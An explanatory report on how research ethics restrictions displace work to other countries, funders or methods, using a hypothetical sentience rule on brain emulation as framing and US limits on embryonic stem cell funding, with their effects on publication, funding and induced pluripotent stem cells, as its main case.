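# Research ethics restrictions and the displacement of work to less scrutinized methods

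## What counts as a restriction displacing research?

Research ethics restrictions are rules that forbid, limit or withhold money from a kind of research because of the harm it does or might do. Governments, funders and professional bodies have applied them to work on human embryos, animals and dangerous pathogens. Some researchers respond by giving up the work. Others continue it in another country, by another method, with other funding or in a legal category that the restriction does not cover. Research is displaced when a restriction causes it to move in one of these ways.

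The same thing could happen in brain emulation, a field that such rules have hardly reached. Brain emulation is the attempt to copy the working of a brain into software, and a good enough copy might suffer. Anders Sandberg, who studies the ethics of emulation, said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that a suffering human emulation would be as bad as a suffering human. He added that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whose makers would owe them care. If a legislature responded to these concerns by making emulation hard to pursue, researchers might stop, or they might turn to building ordinary trained AI, which the same law would not require anyone to check for suffering. Whether the law prevented any suffering would then depend on how many researchers switched and what they built.

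### Terms

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It is different from intelligence. In *Worry About Sentient AI*, Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, told Strickland that an AI system might learn to reflect, and even acquire a sense of self, without feeling anything. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he tied moral concern to sentience alone, so a sentient being matters whether or not it has language or reason.

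A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain does. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original by any means. An emulation gives the same outputs through the same internal causes. They use the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Most progress so far has been on worms, flies and young zebrafish, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

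People build de novo AI, such as today's large language models, by training or design rather than by copying a brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) places neuromorphic AI between emulation and de novo AI because it borrows features of the brain's architecture without copying anyone's brain. Neuromorphic AI depends on hardware and neuroscience, as emulation does, so emulation researchers looking for other work might find it easier to switch to than language models.

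A sentience rule is a law, funding condition or professional norm meant to prevent the creation or mistreatment of sentient artificial systems. Such a rule could restrict emulation but not de novo AI. Birch's views offer some support for this distinction. He told Strickland that emulating an animal nervous system is the most obvious route to sentient AI, and he does not regard current language models as candidates for sentience.

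### The instruments

Restrictions differ in what they act on, and this affects which ways out remain open.

- A funding condition limits what public money may pay for and leaves the work legal if others pay. In 1995 the US Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, as Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, recount.
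- A ban on conduct forbids the work itself, whoever pays. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed one: Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, calls for a worldwide prohibition until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.
- A marketing ban stops the sale of products made or tested in a prohibited way, wherever that was done. The European Union's ban on selling animal-tested cosmetics is an example.
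- A research pause halts a kind of research for a time. Researchers may adopt it themselves, or a funder or government may impose it, as the US government did in 2014 when it stopped new funding for certain experiments that could make influenza viruses more dangerous.

Actual rules often combine these. Metzinger's ban has an end date, as a pause would. A licensing system bans conduct but lets a regulator grant exceptions. Birch suggests animal research oversight as a possible model for AI, with researchers disclosing the harms and benefits they expect. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has paused new submissions to its registry of embryonic stem cells, which can become any cell type in the body and are obtained by destroying an early human embryo. Because NIH grants cover only registered cell lines, this pause also works as a funding condition, and privately funded laboratories can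 go on as before. *Public Comment* (2026), from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, welcomes the NIH's review.

### Where the work can go

Relocation means the same work continues in another country or institution. A clear example would be an emulation group moving its scanners from a country that bans the work to one that does not.

Research can change funders while the laboratory and the experiment stay the same. James Thomson's group in Wisconsin, which first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, used money from the biotechnology company Geron when federal rules all but excluded public support.

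In method substitution, researchers pursue the same goal with a different technique. For example, a biologist who needs cells that can turn into any tissue may reprogram adult cells to behave much like embryonic stem cells. Making these cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, does not require an embryo.

In reclassification, much the same work continues under a law or category that the restriction does not reach. A company might run an animal test on a cosmetic ingredient because chemicals law requires it. A narrow definition can also leave work outside a restriction. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes a hypothetical emulation called Emma. Many of her starting parameters are averages over thousands of scanned brains, so a statute that defined emulation as the copy of a particular brain would arguably not cover her.

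Moving from brain emulation to de novo AI is method substitution only for some researchers. Zanichelli and colleagues list several reasons for emulating brains, including understanding how perception and memory arise, testing treatments for neurological illness, and building AI whose architecture resembles ours. A researcher with the last of these aims can still pursue it by training models. One who wants to know how a zebrafish brain controls the eyes cannot find out by training a chatbot. If she loses her permit and takes a job at an AI company, she has ended her research rather than continued it by another method. What she builds there may still matter for suffering, so the report should include such career changes but count them separately from method substitution.

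Each kind of restriction favours some of these routes. A funding condition encourages researchers to change funders. Under a ban on conducting the research, changing funders doesn't help within the country, but researchers can still move the work abroad. A marketing ban makes relocation useless for any firm that still wants to sell in that market, because the firm can't sell the product there wherever it was tested. Under a pause, researchers can also wait. If the work resumes unchanged once the pause ends, the delay may be a harm or a benefit of the rule, but it is not displacement in the sense used here.

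### What a case has to show

A case counts as displacement only if the restricted work fell, the substitute work rose, and there is reason to think the restriction caused both changes. A rise in foreign, private or unregulated work after a restriction is weak evidence by itself.

Criminologists have studied displacement for longer than science policy researchers have, because police forces want to know whether guarding one street merely sends burglars to the next. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* introduced the weighted displacement quotient, a measure that requires crime to have fallen in the area where the police acted. Without that fall, nobody can attribute a rise next door to displacement. Similarly, if emulation research continued at full strength under a new law, growth in AI research would not be displacement.

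It is harder to establish what would have happened without the rule, because nobody can observe it. Scientific fields also grow and shrink for other reasons, so comparing the years before and after a rule doesn't isolate its effect. Researchers usually address this with a comparison group, a similar field that the rule did not affect, to estimate how the restricted field would have developed. Furman and colleagues set three tests for such a group: the policy must not affect it, it must have resembled the restricted field beforehand, and there must be reason to expect that the restricted field would have followed the same path without the policy. For embryonic stem cells, they mainly chose RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that was a breakthrough of the same years and that the stem cell policy did not affect.

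Their statistical technique, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the restricted group. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a country restricts emulation, and comparable fields grow by 20 percent over the same period.

| Papers a year | Before the rule | Expected without the rule | Observed after the rule | Estimated effect |
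|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted work | 100 | 120 | 60 | −60 |
| Substitute work | 200 | 240 | 270 | +30 |

The displacement rate is the amount of substitute work a restriction causes, divided by the amount of restricted work it prevents. Measured against the expected figures, the rule prevented 60 restricted papers and caused 30 substitute papers, so the rate is one half. The raw figures, a loss of 40 papers and a gain of 70, would have given a rate of 1.75, as if the rule had caused more substitute work than the restricted work it prevented. Even the corrected rate counts all papers equally, which is convenient but may be badly wrong when the two kinds of work differ in cost or in potential for harm.

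A field to which work may have moved makes a poor comparison group. If emulation researchers moved to de novo AI, for example, they would enlarge that field, and comparing emulation with it would make the loss in emulation look larger than it was. For this reason, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guidance for police separates three areas: the one where the police act, the one to which crime might shift, and a control area. The Center adds that the second need not be a place, since trouble can shift from a subway to a bus system, or from one tactic to another.

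Timing also counts as evidence, but Furman and colleagues stress that the policy change should come as a surprise. If researchers saw it coming and had begun to leave, or if the state of the science prompted the policy, the order of events no longer shows whether the policy caused the shift in research.

The measure used to detect displacement can also mislead. Furman and colleagues track later papers that cite a core set of early ones, which works well for tracing who continued a line of research and where. They warn that this method is less suited to studying a policy that drives researchers out of the line altogether, and that it would fail if scientists changed their citations to escape a funder's attention. A citation study may therefore detect relocation but miss a switch to other methods. A fall in citations could mean that researchers stopped, or that they are now doing different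 work under another name.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and that the total is probably under 5,000 even with the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software included. If all 500 moved to de novo AI, the totals for AI research would barely change. Evidence of displacement would have to come from following individual researchers, asking them why they moved, and checking whether those most affected by the rule were the most likely to move.

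We have no reason to presume displacement before checking for it. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced* (2022) notes that moving elsewhere takes offenders effort and determination. It argues that displacement is often outweighed by offenders stopping or by the benefit spreading to places that nobody targeted. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Weisburd* summarises that criminologist's controlled study in Jersey City, where concentrated policing of drug and prostitution markets somewhat reduced crime in nearby areas instead of pushing it there. A sentience law covering emulation might have a similar side effect if it led AI companies to look for suffering in their own systems.

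The analogy with burglars gives weak grounds for optimism because scientists, unlike burglars, have networks abroad and long training in one subject. Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a funding rule most readily when the field is exciting, other money is available, and most of them reject the reason for the rule.

### Whether the result is better or worse

Showing that work moved does not establish whether the restriction did any good. The same experiment may run abroad under the same conditions, in which case the harm has left the restricting country but none of it has been prevented. The work may instead move to something better, such as a method that reaches the same goal without the harm. It may also move to something worse, or to a setting with no oversight.

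The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls a shift "benign" if it leaves less harm than before and "malign" if it makes matters worse. If crime falls by 100 in one area and rises by 50 in another, the shift is benign, provided the crimes are no more serious. Even a high displacement rate can therefore leave less harm overall. Whether a shift is benign can also depend on which harm is counted. Eth reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AI is the type most dangerous to humans, because it would be messy and would lack the compassion of a copied person. A shift from emulation to neuromorphic AI might prevent some machine suffering but leave people less safe.

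Less scrutiny does not by itself mean more harm. How much a system suffers depends on what it is, and scrutiny affects only whether anyone finds out and does something about it. If language models feel nothing, a researcher who abandons a mouse emulation to train one has removed a risk, even though nobody will inspect the new work. If they do feel something, the switch could be much worse than continuing with the emulation, and the lack of checks would help to hide the harm. The model's behaviour will not settle whether it feels anything because, as Birch told Strickland, a language model may have learned from its training data everything it needs to persuade people that it is sentient.

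Emulation also receives little scrutiny at present. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* observes that researchers often run large brain simulations with no apparent ethical reflection, and cites a 2024 study of Parkinson's disease whose authors remark in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limits. Work that shifted from emulation to de novo AI would therefore be moving to a less scrutinized method only if the rule on emulation brought real scrutiny.

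## Did US limits on embryonic stem cell funding move the research elsewhere?

From August 2001 to March 2009, the US government paid for research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from lines that already existed when the policy began. A line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so many groups can share it. Scientists and members of Congress warned that the research would move to Britain and Asia. Some American work stalled for two or three years. After that, most of the evidence suggests that researchers stayed in the country and found other money.

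### What the policy allowed and forbade

President George W. Bush announced the policy on 9 August 2001. Federal money could support research on a stem cell line only if scientists had taken the cells from the embryo by that date. The embryo had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have given informed consent and received no payment. Federal money could not support cloning or the creation of embryos for research.

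The limits applied only to federal funding, not to private, state or local money. A company could still derive new stem cell lines (extract the cells and get them to multiply), and a university could study those lines with a donor's money. Some states had stricter laws. Louisiana, for example, banned destroying embryos for any purpose.

The Dickey-Wicker Amendment already barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, and Congress has renewed it every year since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013), the health department's chief lawyer concluded in January 1999 that the amendment did not cover embryonic stem cells, because they are not embryos and cannot become embryos. NIH could therefore fund research on cells that others had extracted with private money. It issued guidelines on that basis in August 2000 and invited applications. The Bush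 administration halted the process in April 2001, before NIH had awarded any grants.

The 2001 policy was a restriction compared with the guidelines of 2000, but not compared with earlier spending. NIH had never paid for research on human embryonic stem cells before the policy, and it approved its first spending on them in February 2002. Researchers lost the prospect of federal money for new cell lines, but no existing grants.

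That prospect mattered because only 21 of the 78 old lines that NIH listed as eligible proved usable. A laboratory that used federal money for these lines and other money for newer ones had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate. The Congressional Research Service notes that groups often built duplicate laboratories with funds that could have gone into research.

President Barack Obama revoked the policy on 9 March 2009. NIH opened a new registry of eligible lines that December, and it held 200 by January 2013. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment stayed in force, so researchers still needed non-federal money to derive new lines.

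### The early loss and the recovery

Furman and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of the loss, using RNA interference as their main comparison field. They started with 16 seminal papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a list NIH compiled in June 2001, and 51 core papers on RNA interference. For each year from 1996 to 2007, they counted the papers that cited these and noted whether the author responsible for each citing paper worked in the United States. They then compared how the balance between American and foreign citations changed in the two fields.

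In the study's summary, US output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, but the detailed estimates vary by year. Relative to other countries, US output was 51 percent below expectation in 2001, 59 percent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was about 21 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

These percentages measure the gap between the United States and the rest of the world, so they overstate the loss if work moved abroad. Suppose American and foreign laboratories would each have published 100 papers, but 20 of the American papers moved overseas. American laboratories would then publish 80 papers and foreign laboratories 120. American output would be a third lower than foreign output, even though the United States had lost only a fifth of its papers and the world had lost none.

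If much of the research had moved abroad, foreign output should also have risen above the level predicted from RNA interference research. In Furman and colleagues' baseline estimates, foreign output of embryonic stem cell research is somewhat above that level in every period, but never by a statistically significant amount. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for a considerable rise, so the data neither establish relocation nor rule it out.

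The timing also makes the policy's effect hard to isolate. Bush announced it in August 2001, and Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers published in 2001 must have been under way before the announcement. They attribute that year's drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, and they accept that uncertainty, rather than the policy's terms, may have discouraged research in the following years as well. An earlier gap of 37 percent in 1999, which was of borderline statistical significance, had mostly closed by 2000. Even so, the loss in 2002 and 2003 is large and appears with every comparison group in the study.

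One of those groups was other stem cell research, which uses cells from adults or animals. Researchers could easily switch into this field, so it is a poor main comparison, but it can hint at whether many did. The loss looked smaller against this field than against RNA interference, at 36 percent in 2002 and 2003 and zero after that. If many Americans had switched, it would have looked larger. This is some evidence against a large shift to other stem cells, though a general loss of confidence in stem cell work could have hidden one.

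The recovery was strongest at rich universities. Over the whole period, output fell by about 33 percent at the 25 leading US research universities and by about 46 percent at other American institutions. The leading universities almost fully recovered after 2003, while the others had made up only part of their loss by 2007. Researchers said in interviews that the policy hurt most where federal money was hardest to replace.

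The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues also fell less than the number with only American authors. It dipped in 2001, but Furman and colleagues found no effect from the funding limits after that.

### Ten years of papers

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) concludes that, after a slow start, the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of US research. The study compared the authors' countries for 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, 78,092 papers on other stem cells and 13,813 on RNA interference. American authors contributed to 34 percent of the embryonic stem cell papers, 31 percent of those on other stem cells, counting back to 1980, and 34 percent of those on RNA interference.

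They also sorted other countries by how strict their rules were. The "stricter" group has ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, and the "looser" group has 34, including Britain, China, Israel and South Korea.

| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
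| Countries with looser rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with stricter rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Countries with stricter rules produced less than half the share of embryonic stem cell papers that their strength in related fields would suggest. Germany produced 4 percent of these papers, compared with 8 percent of papers on other stem cells and 7 percent of those on RNA interference. *Countries' Biomedical Publications and Attraction Scores* similarly reports that Italy and Germany scored near the bottom and that scores rose as countries' rules became more permissive.

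These countries often restricted the research itself. In Germany, scientists could not derive new stem cell lines and could study only imported lines from before 2002. Oliver Brüstle, a stem cell researcher at the University of Bonn, said he thought every day about taking his work elsewhere (Russo, 2005, *Follow the Money*). Such restrictions plausibly suppressed more research than the US funding limits did, but the comparison cannot prove it, because countries with strict laws may also have been less interested in the research to begin with.

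The table also does not show that German or Japanese work moved to Britain or Israel. A country's share rises when other countries publish less, even if its own output has not changed.

From 2002 to 2010, US embryonic stem cell scientists wrote papers with partners in countries with looser rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in stricter ones. In the comparison fields, the ratio was only 1.5. According to a table in the study by Vakili and colleagues, looser countries also produced about 4.9 times as many embryonic stem cell papers as stricter ones, and about 1.5 times as many papers in the comparison fields. Americans therefore worked with each group of countries roughly in proportion to its output. This is a simpler explanation than the one Vakili and colleagues suggest, which is that Americans used these partnerships as a hedge against the rules at home. The ratio of 3.9 may reflect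 German and Japanese law more than Bush's policy.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two findings can be reconciled because Furman and colleagues measured the loss year by year, while Vakili and colleagues mostly compared totals for the whole decade. Even a severe early loss could have little effect on those totals, since only 42 embryonic stem cell papers appeared worldwide in the field's first five years. If American groups had published another 20 papers in those years, the US share of all 1,847 papers would have risen by less than one percentage point.

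Vakili and colleagues also counted only scientists who published on the cells, while Furman and colleagues measured how many were building on the early discoveries in any way, including those who might have entered the field if money had been available. Furman and colleagues recorded nearly 900 citing papers up to the end of 2001 from the nine leading countries alone. Few papers on the cells themselves existed by then, so most of these must have been reviews, commentary or research on related subjects.

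Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, used the narrowest definition, counting only papers that reported original experiments on the cells. By this measure, American groups produced 41.2 percent of the world's papers from 2002 to 2006 and 41.6 percent from 2007 to 2011. Löser and colleagues say this clearly refutes a relative decline. The US share did hold steady between the two periods, but both began after the policy did, so the comparison cannot reveal a drop in 2001 or 2002. The early counts are also very small, with only 31 such papers published worldwide in 2003, 14 of them American.

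Löser and colleagues also object to using RNA interference as a benchmark, because any competent molecular biologist can use it, whereas embryonic stem cells are scarce and hard to keep alive, and few people knew how to handle them. The criticism is fair, but the direction of the resulting error is unclear. An easy technique should spread abroad quickly, which would lower the US share of RNA interference papers and make the American loss in stem cells look smaller than it was.

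The early years are the most relevant to a legislator, because a funding condition like this can hold a young field back for two or three years while researchers look for other money. Whether that is a large effect depends on how much the delay matters.

### The work closest to the ethical objection

The ethical dispute was about destroying embryos, which happens when scientists derive a new stem cell line. In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, Moon and Cho (2014) sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 into derivation, differentiation (turning stem cells into other cell types) and medical applications. A paper could fall into more than one group. Fewer than a tenth concerned derivation.

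The US share of derivation papers fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27 percent in 2006–2008. Over the same three periods, its share of differentiation papers rose from 25 to 32 and then 33 percent. In 2002–2005, China and Britain each increased their share of derivation papers by about 17 percentage points, and South Korea by about 8. All three then lost part of those gains as the US share recovered.

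This is the closest thing in the American case to a record of relocation, but it rests on very few papers. The American share of derivation papers fell while work abroad rose, and the pattern reversed when domestic funding improved. The number of American derivation papers grew throughout, from two in the first period to five in the second and 30 in the third. If the American share of these papers in 2002–2005 had matched its share of the whole field, the country would have published about eleven, roughly six more than it did.

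Moon and Cho reject the idea that Americans derived fewer lines simply because they had enough, citing other researchers' count that only four of the federally approved lines were in active use. But the 2001 policy cannot be the whole explanation, because the Dickey-Wicker Amendment already barred federal funding for derivation. Bush's policy made deriving new lines less worthwhile, since nobody could use a federal grant to study them.

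American derivation papers were also more likely to have a foreign co-author. Seventy percent did, compared with 37 percent for differentiation and 23 percent for RNA interference. Moon and Cho read this as a deliberate response to the restrictions, and for some groups it probably was. However, both American derivation papers from before 2002 also had foreign co-authors. Across embryonic stem cell research, the proportion of American papers with foreign partners fell after the policy, from 10 out of 14 to 43 out of 108. Collaboration helped Americans keep working, but much of it predated the restrictions.

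Foreign governments could also respond to the US limits without any American scientists moving abroad. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews from a doctoral thesis in which stem cell specialists in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. Work that starts in Beijing for this reason still counts as relocation in the sense used here.

### Who paid instead

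James Thomson's group in Wisconsin continued to receive funding from the company Geron, while other researchers turned to donors. Harvard set up its Stem Cell Institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million by 2006. Johns Hopkins, Stanford and several other institutions received private pledges of more than $10 million each. Furman and colleagues estimate from such pledges that private funding roughly matched federal funding in the years after 2001, but nobody kept a full account.

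State governments came later with larger sums. California's programme, which grew out of the Proposition 71 ballot initiative, was the most important. Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey also began funding the research in 2005 or 2006, and Maryland and New York followed in 2007 or 2008. Vakili and colleagues put state support at $250 million in 2007. For comparison, NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in the 2008 fiscal year. By 2007, however, the states had turned only a limited fraction of the money they had approved into research grants.

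American output began to recover in 2004, but no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. State money therefore cannot have started the recovery, and private donors are the more likely cause.

State funding seems to have affected where the later growth happened. Publication output followed similar paths in all states until about 2007, then rose in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did. California eventually accounted for 30 percent of the country's embryonic stem cell papers and Massachusetts for 12 percent. Both states were already strong in biology, which is probably one reason their governments chose to invest, so the funding does not fully explain their shares. Publication counts also do not measure how many scientists moved between states.

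### The injunction of 2010

Researchers who returned to federal funding after 2009 soon faced another disruption. Opponents of the research sued, arguing that the new NIH guidelines violated the Dickey-Wicker Amendment. Owen-Smith and colleagues, in *Expand and Regularize Funding for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, list the plaintiffs as two adult stem cell researchers, the Christian Medical Association and an embryo adoption agency. On 23 August 2010, Royce Lamberth, a federal judge in Washington, ordered a halt to the funding.

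The order lasted until 9 September, when a higher court suspended it. Scientists with existing grants could keep spending them, but NIH told its own researchers to stop their experiments, which interrupted eight projects. The appeals court later ruled in the government's favour, and in January 2013 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Aaron Levine, a policy researcher at Georgia Tech, surveyed 370 US stem cell scientists that November and published the results as *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011). California Healthline's *Survey* reports that 50 said they were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 that they were shifting away from it, and 44 that policy uncertainty was impeding their work. According to Georgia Tech, some of the effects reached scientists who worked only with less contentious cells.

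The 34 scientists make up about 9 percent of those who answered, and their answers are the most direct evidence of method substitution in the American case. They described their intentions two or three months after the injunction, and the survey could not show whether they carried them out. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to reply. Still, even a 17-day halt that left existing grants alone led that many scientists to talk of changing direction. Similar uncertainty about funding may also account for much of the loss after 2000.

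The question has returned with NIH's current pause on adding new embryonic stem cell lines to its registry, which began on 23 January 2026. NIH (2026) asked the same day for evidence on where other cells could replace embryonic ones. In *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026), FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, asked NIH to lift the pause. The Progress Educational Trust reports that the International Society for Stem Cell Research also asked for this and warned of disruption to clinical research. The government is now openly seeking substitutes for embryonic cells, whereas in 2001 it mainly wanted to avoid spending taxpayers' money on research that used newly destroyed embryos.

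### How much moved, and who oversaw it

None of these studies calculates a displacement rate, and their data are not sufficient to calculate one. They count papers by country, field and sometimes state, but do not record who paid for each paper or what its authors would otherwise have done. American output returned to about the level of its comparison fields, which suggests that by the second half of the decade other funders had replaced most of the federal support that researchers had hoped for. Displacement was therefore mainly a change of funder. A small amount of derivation work probably did move abroad. In 2004 more than 200 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Bush that researchers had already moved to Britain and other countries. Their letter supports the claim that some left, but does not show how many.

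The new money came with less federal oversight, and at first little replaced that oversight. The consent and payment rules in Bush's policy applied only to lines that qualified for federal funds. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published voluntary guidelines in April 2005 because no federal regulation covered the work. The Academies advised every institution to set up a committee of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public to review proposed experiments. They also ruled out paying people for embryos, eggs or sperm. California's stem cell agency wrote its own regulations, which the International Society for Stem Cell Research used as one of its models for international guidelines in 2007.

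Research done without federal funding may have met higher consent standards than federally funded research. When NIH wrote detailed consent requirements in 2009, some people worried that the stem cell lines Bush had approved would fail them, because such requirements were not common practice before 2006. Standards abroad varied. British researchers worked under a national regulator. In South Korea, Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. An American co-author accused him of ethical misconduct, and his university later found that he had fabricated the results. There is no evidence that US policy caused Hwang's work, but an American looking for a partner in a permissive country could have found one in either Britain or South Korea.

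None of this oversight stopped researchers from destroying embryos, which was what the policy's supporters objected to. A Harvard researcher who searched the scientific literature found at least 783 lines from embryos left over after fertility treatment, far more than the 21 usable lines of 2001. Bush had said that he wanted to avoid "taxpayer funding that would sanction or encourage further destruction" of embryos. By that standard the policy worked, because the federal government did not fund research on new lines for almost eight years. But at most it delayed the destruction of embryos rather than reducing it.

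## Did the same limits bring about induced pluripotent stem cells?

In November 2007, two laboratories reported that they had made induced pluripotent stem cells from human skin cells. The record gives little support to the claim, soon made by supporters of President Bush's policy, that its funding limits led to the discovery. If the claim is right, the limits did much more than delay the destruction of embryos, because they pushed scientists towards a method that reaches the same goal without destroying them. But the scientist who first made such cells worked in Japan, and by his own account he decided to look for an alternative before the US policy existed. The evidence that the limits helped the use of the new cells to spread is stronger, though weaker than it first looks.

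### How reprogramming works

Cells specialise as an embryo develops. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, showed that they can return to an unspecialised state, which biologists had long believed impossible. Her makers transferred an adult sheep cell into an egg whose nucleus they had removed, and an embryo developed from it. Researchers hoped to use the same technique to make human stem cells matched to a patient, so that the patient's immune system would accept them. But this would take large numbers of human eggs and create cloned human embryos. Hauskeller and Weber (2011), in *Framing pluripotency*, noted that nobody had yet obtained a human stem cell line this way.

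Reprogramming needs neither eggs nor embryos. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto used a virus to carry four genes into mouse skin cells. The genes returned the cells to a state in which they could become any tissue. In November 2007, his group reported the same result with human cells, as did James Thomson's group in Wisconsin, which used a different combination of genes. *The End of the Stem Cell Wars* lists Thomson's genes as Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Lin28. These first induced cells were far from ready for use in patients, partly because the virus could cause mutations and one of the genes used was known to promote cancer. Researchers developed less risky methods within about two years.

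### Who claimed the credit

The writer Wesley J. Smith made the causal argument in First Things' *Lead Into Gold*. He said Bush's policy had kept the moral value of the embryo in public debate. He argued that without the policy, the rush for new treatments would have pushed the ethical question aside, and by 2007 politicians would have been arguing over federal money for human cloning.

The columnist Charles Krauthammer also praised Bush, in a piece reprinted as The Irish Times' *Bush's stem cell stance thoroughly vindicated*, but his claim differed from Smith's. First Things quotes him as saying that Bush was right, though not necessarily about where to draw the line. Krauthammer would have allowed research on embryos left over from fertility treatment. A policy can look wise after a discovery without having caused it, and much of the praise in 2007 confused the two. Commentary (2008) was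 sympathetic to Bush but more careful, conceding that nobody knew enough to say whether his refusal had played a role in turning scientists to a different approach.

Thomson rejected the claim that Bush deserved credit for the breakthrough. In *Standing in the Way of Stem Cell Research*, he and Alan Leshner, then the executive publisher of the journal *Science*, wrote that it came despite the restrictions and that both teams had depended entirely on earlier research with embryonic stem cells. Thomson also said, as quoted in CBS News' *Bush And The Stem Cells*, that the political controversy had set the field back four or five years. The reasoning was that scientists had to study embryonic cells before they could learn to do without them.

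James Fossett, who worked on bioethics policy at the Rockefeller Institute of Government, added an economic objection in *Bush and iPS cells*. He argued that scientists had good reason to look for simpler and cheaper ways of making stem cells whatever the president thought. The interviews that Hauskeller and Weber conducted in 2008 support him. One researcher in Germany called induced cells the "holy grail" of a ten-year search for patient-matched cells, and complained that cloning was laborious and expensive. That search would have gone on even if nobody had objected to using embryos.

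### What moved Yamanaka and Thomson

In an interview soon after the 2007 discovery, Yamanaka told the *New York Times* that about eight years earlier he had looked at a human embryo through a microscope at a friend's fertility clinic. He was struck by how little it differed from his daughters, and thought there must be another way to do the research. That puts the visit around 1999, before Bush took office.

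The story is a recollection, and scientists tend to tidy up such stories after a success. The US policy is also an unlikely cause because limits on American federal grants did not bind a Japanese laboratory, and Yamanaka's first success was in mice, which the US limits on human embryonic stem cells did not cover. Japan had fairly strict rules on human embryonic stem cells, and these may have made an alternative more attractive to him. In that case, Japanese rather than American restrictions would have encouraged the discovery.

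The US government did promote alternatives, but late. In June 2007, Bush ordered the health department to support research on making pluripotent stem cells without destroying embryos. Yamanaka had reported his mouse cells almost a year earlier, and both groups reported human cells only five months after the order. Money awarded under it can have had little to do with either result.

The case for an American influence therefore rests on Thomson, who worked under the policy and had moral doubts. *Time to Reprogram the Stem Cell Debate*, from the US Catholic bishops' conference, quotes him as saying that anyone who is not at least a little uncomfortable with embryonic stem cell research has not thought about it enough. Opponents of the research emphasized this remark. But his discomfort with destroying embryos does not show that the funding rule influenced him, and he blamed the politics for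 slowing him down. Even if the policy did steer him towards reprogramming, Yamanaka's group produced human cells in the same month, so the world would have had them anyway.

Thomson's own estimate of a four- or five-year delay also deserves some doubt. Nine years passed between the first human embryonic stem cells and the first human induced ones, so a delay that long would mean scientists could have made the discovery in roughly half the time. The steep drop in American output after 2001 lasted only two or three years, and laboratories abroad kept working. Thomson was speaking about the whole field and about a controversy that began before Bush's policy, so his figure does not measure how much the 2001 limits delayed this discovery.

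His argument that reprogramming depended on embryonic cells is stronger, but it counts most against a complete ban. Smith replied that the old lines Bush had approved should be enough for any basic research that still required embryonic cells. Perhaps a stricter rule would have blocked the discovery, while the actual rule only slowed some of the groups that might have made it.

The ethical objection itself does seem to have influenced the discovery. Yamanaka took it seriously even though no American rule required him to. Persuading scientists that their present method is wrong might therefore help lead them to a harmless one, even if no legislature acts.

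### Did the limits speed up adoption?

Even if the policy did not cause the discovery, it could have encouraged laboratories to adopt it. Scott, McCormick and colleagues (2011) examined this in *Democracy Derived?*, using 2,086 papers on embryonic and induced cells and a survey of 118 researchers at a 2010 conference in San Francisco.

Researchers took up induced cells much faster than they had embryonic cells. Two papers on human induced cells appeared in 2007, and 161 papers used them in 2010. Only 12 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in 2001, according to a Stanford news release, *Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research would also hurt iPS cell research* (Conger, 2011). Conger reports that the researchers attributed the difference primarily to policy. The published article more cautiously attributes it "in part" to policy, and also mentions public controversy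 over embryos and the patents that made embryonic lines costly to obtain.

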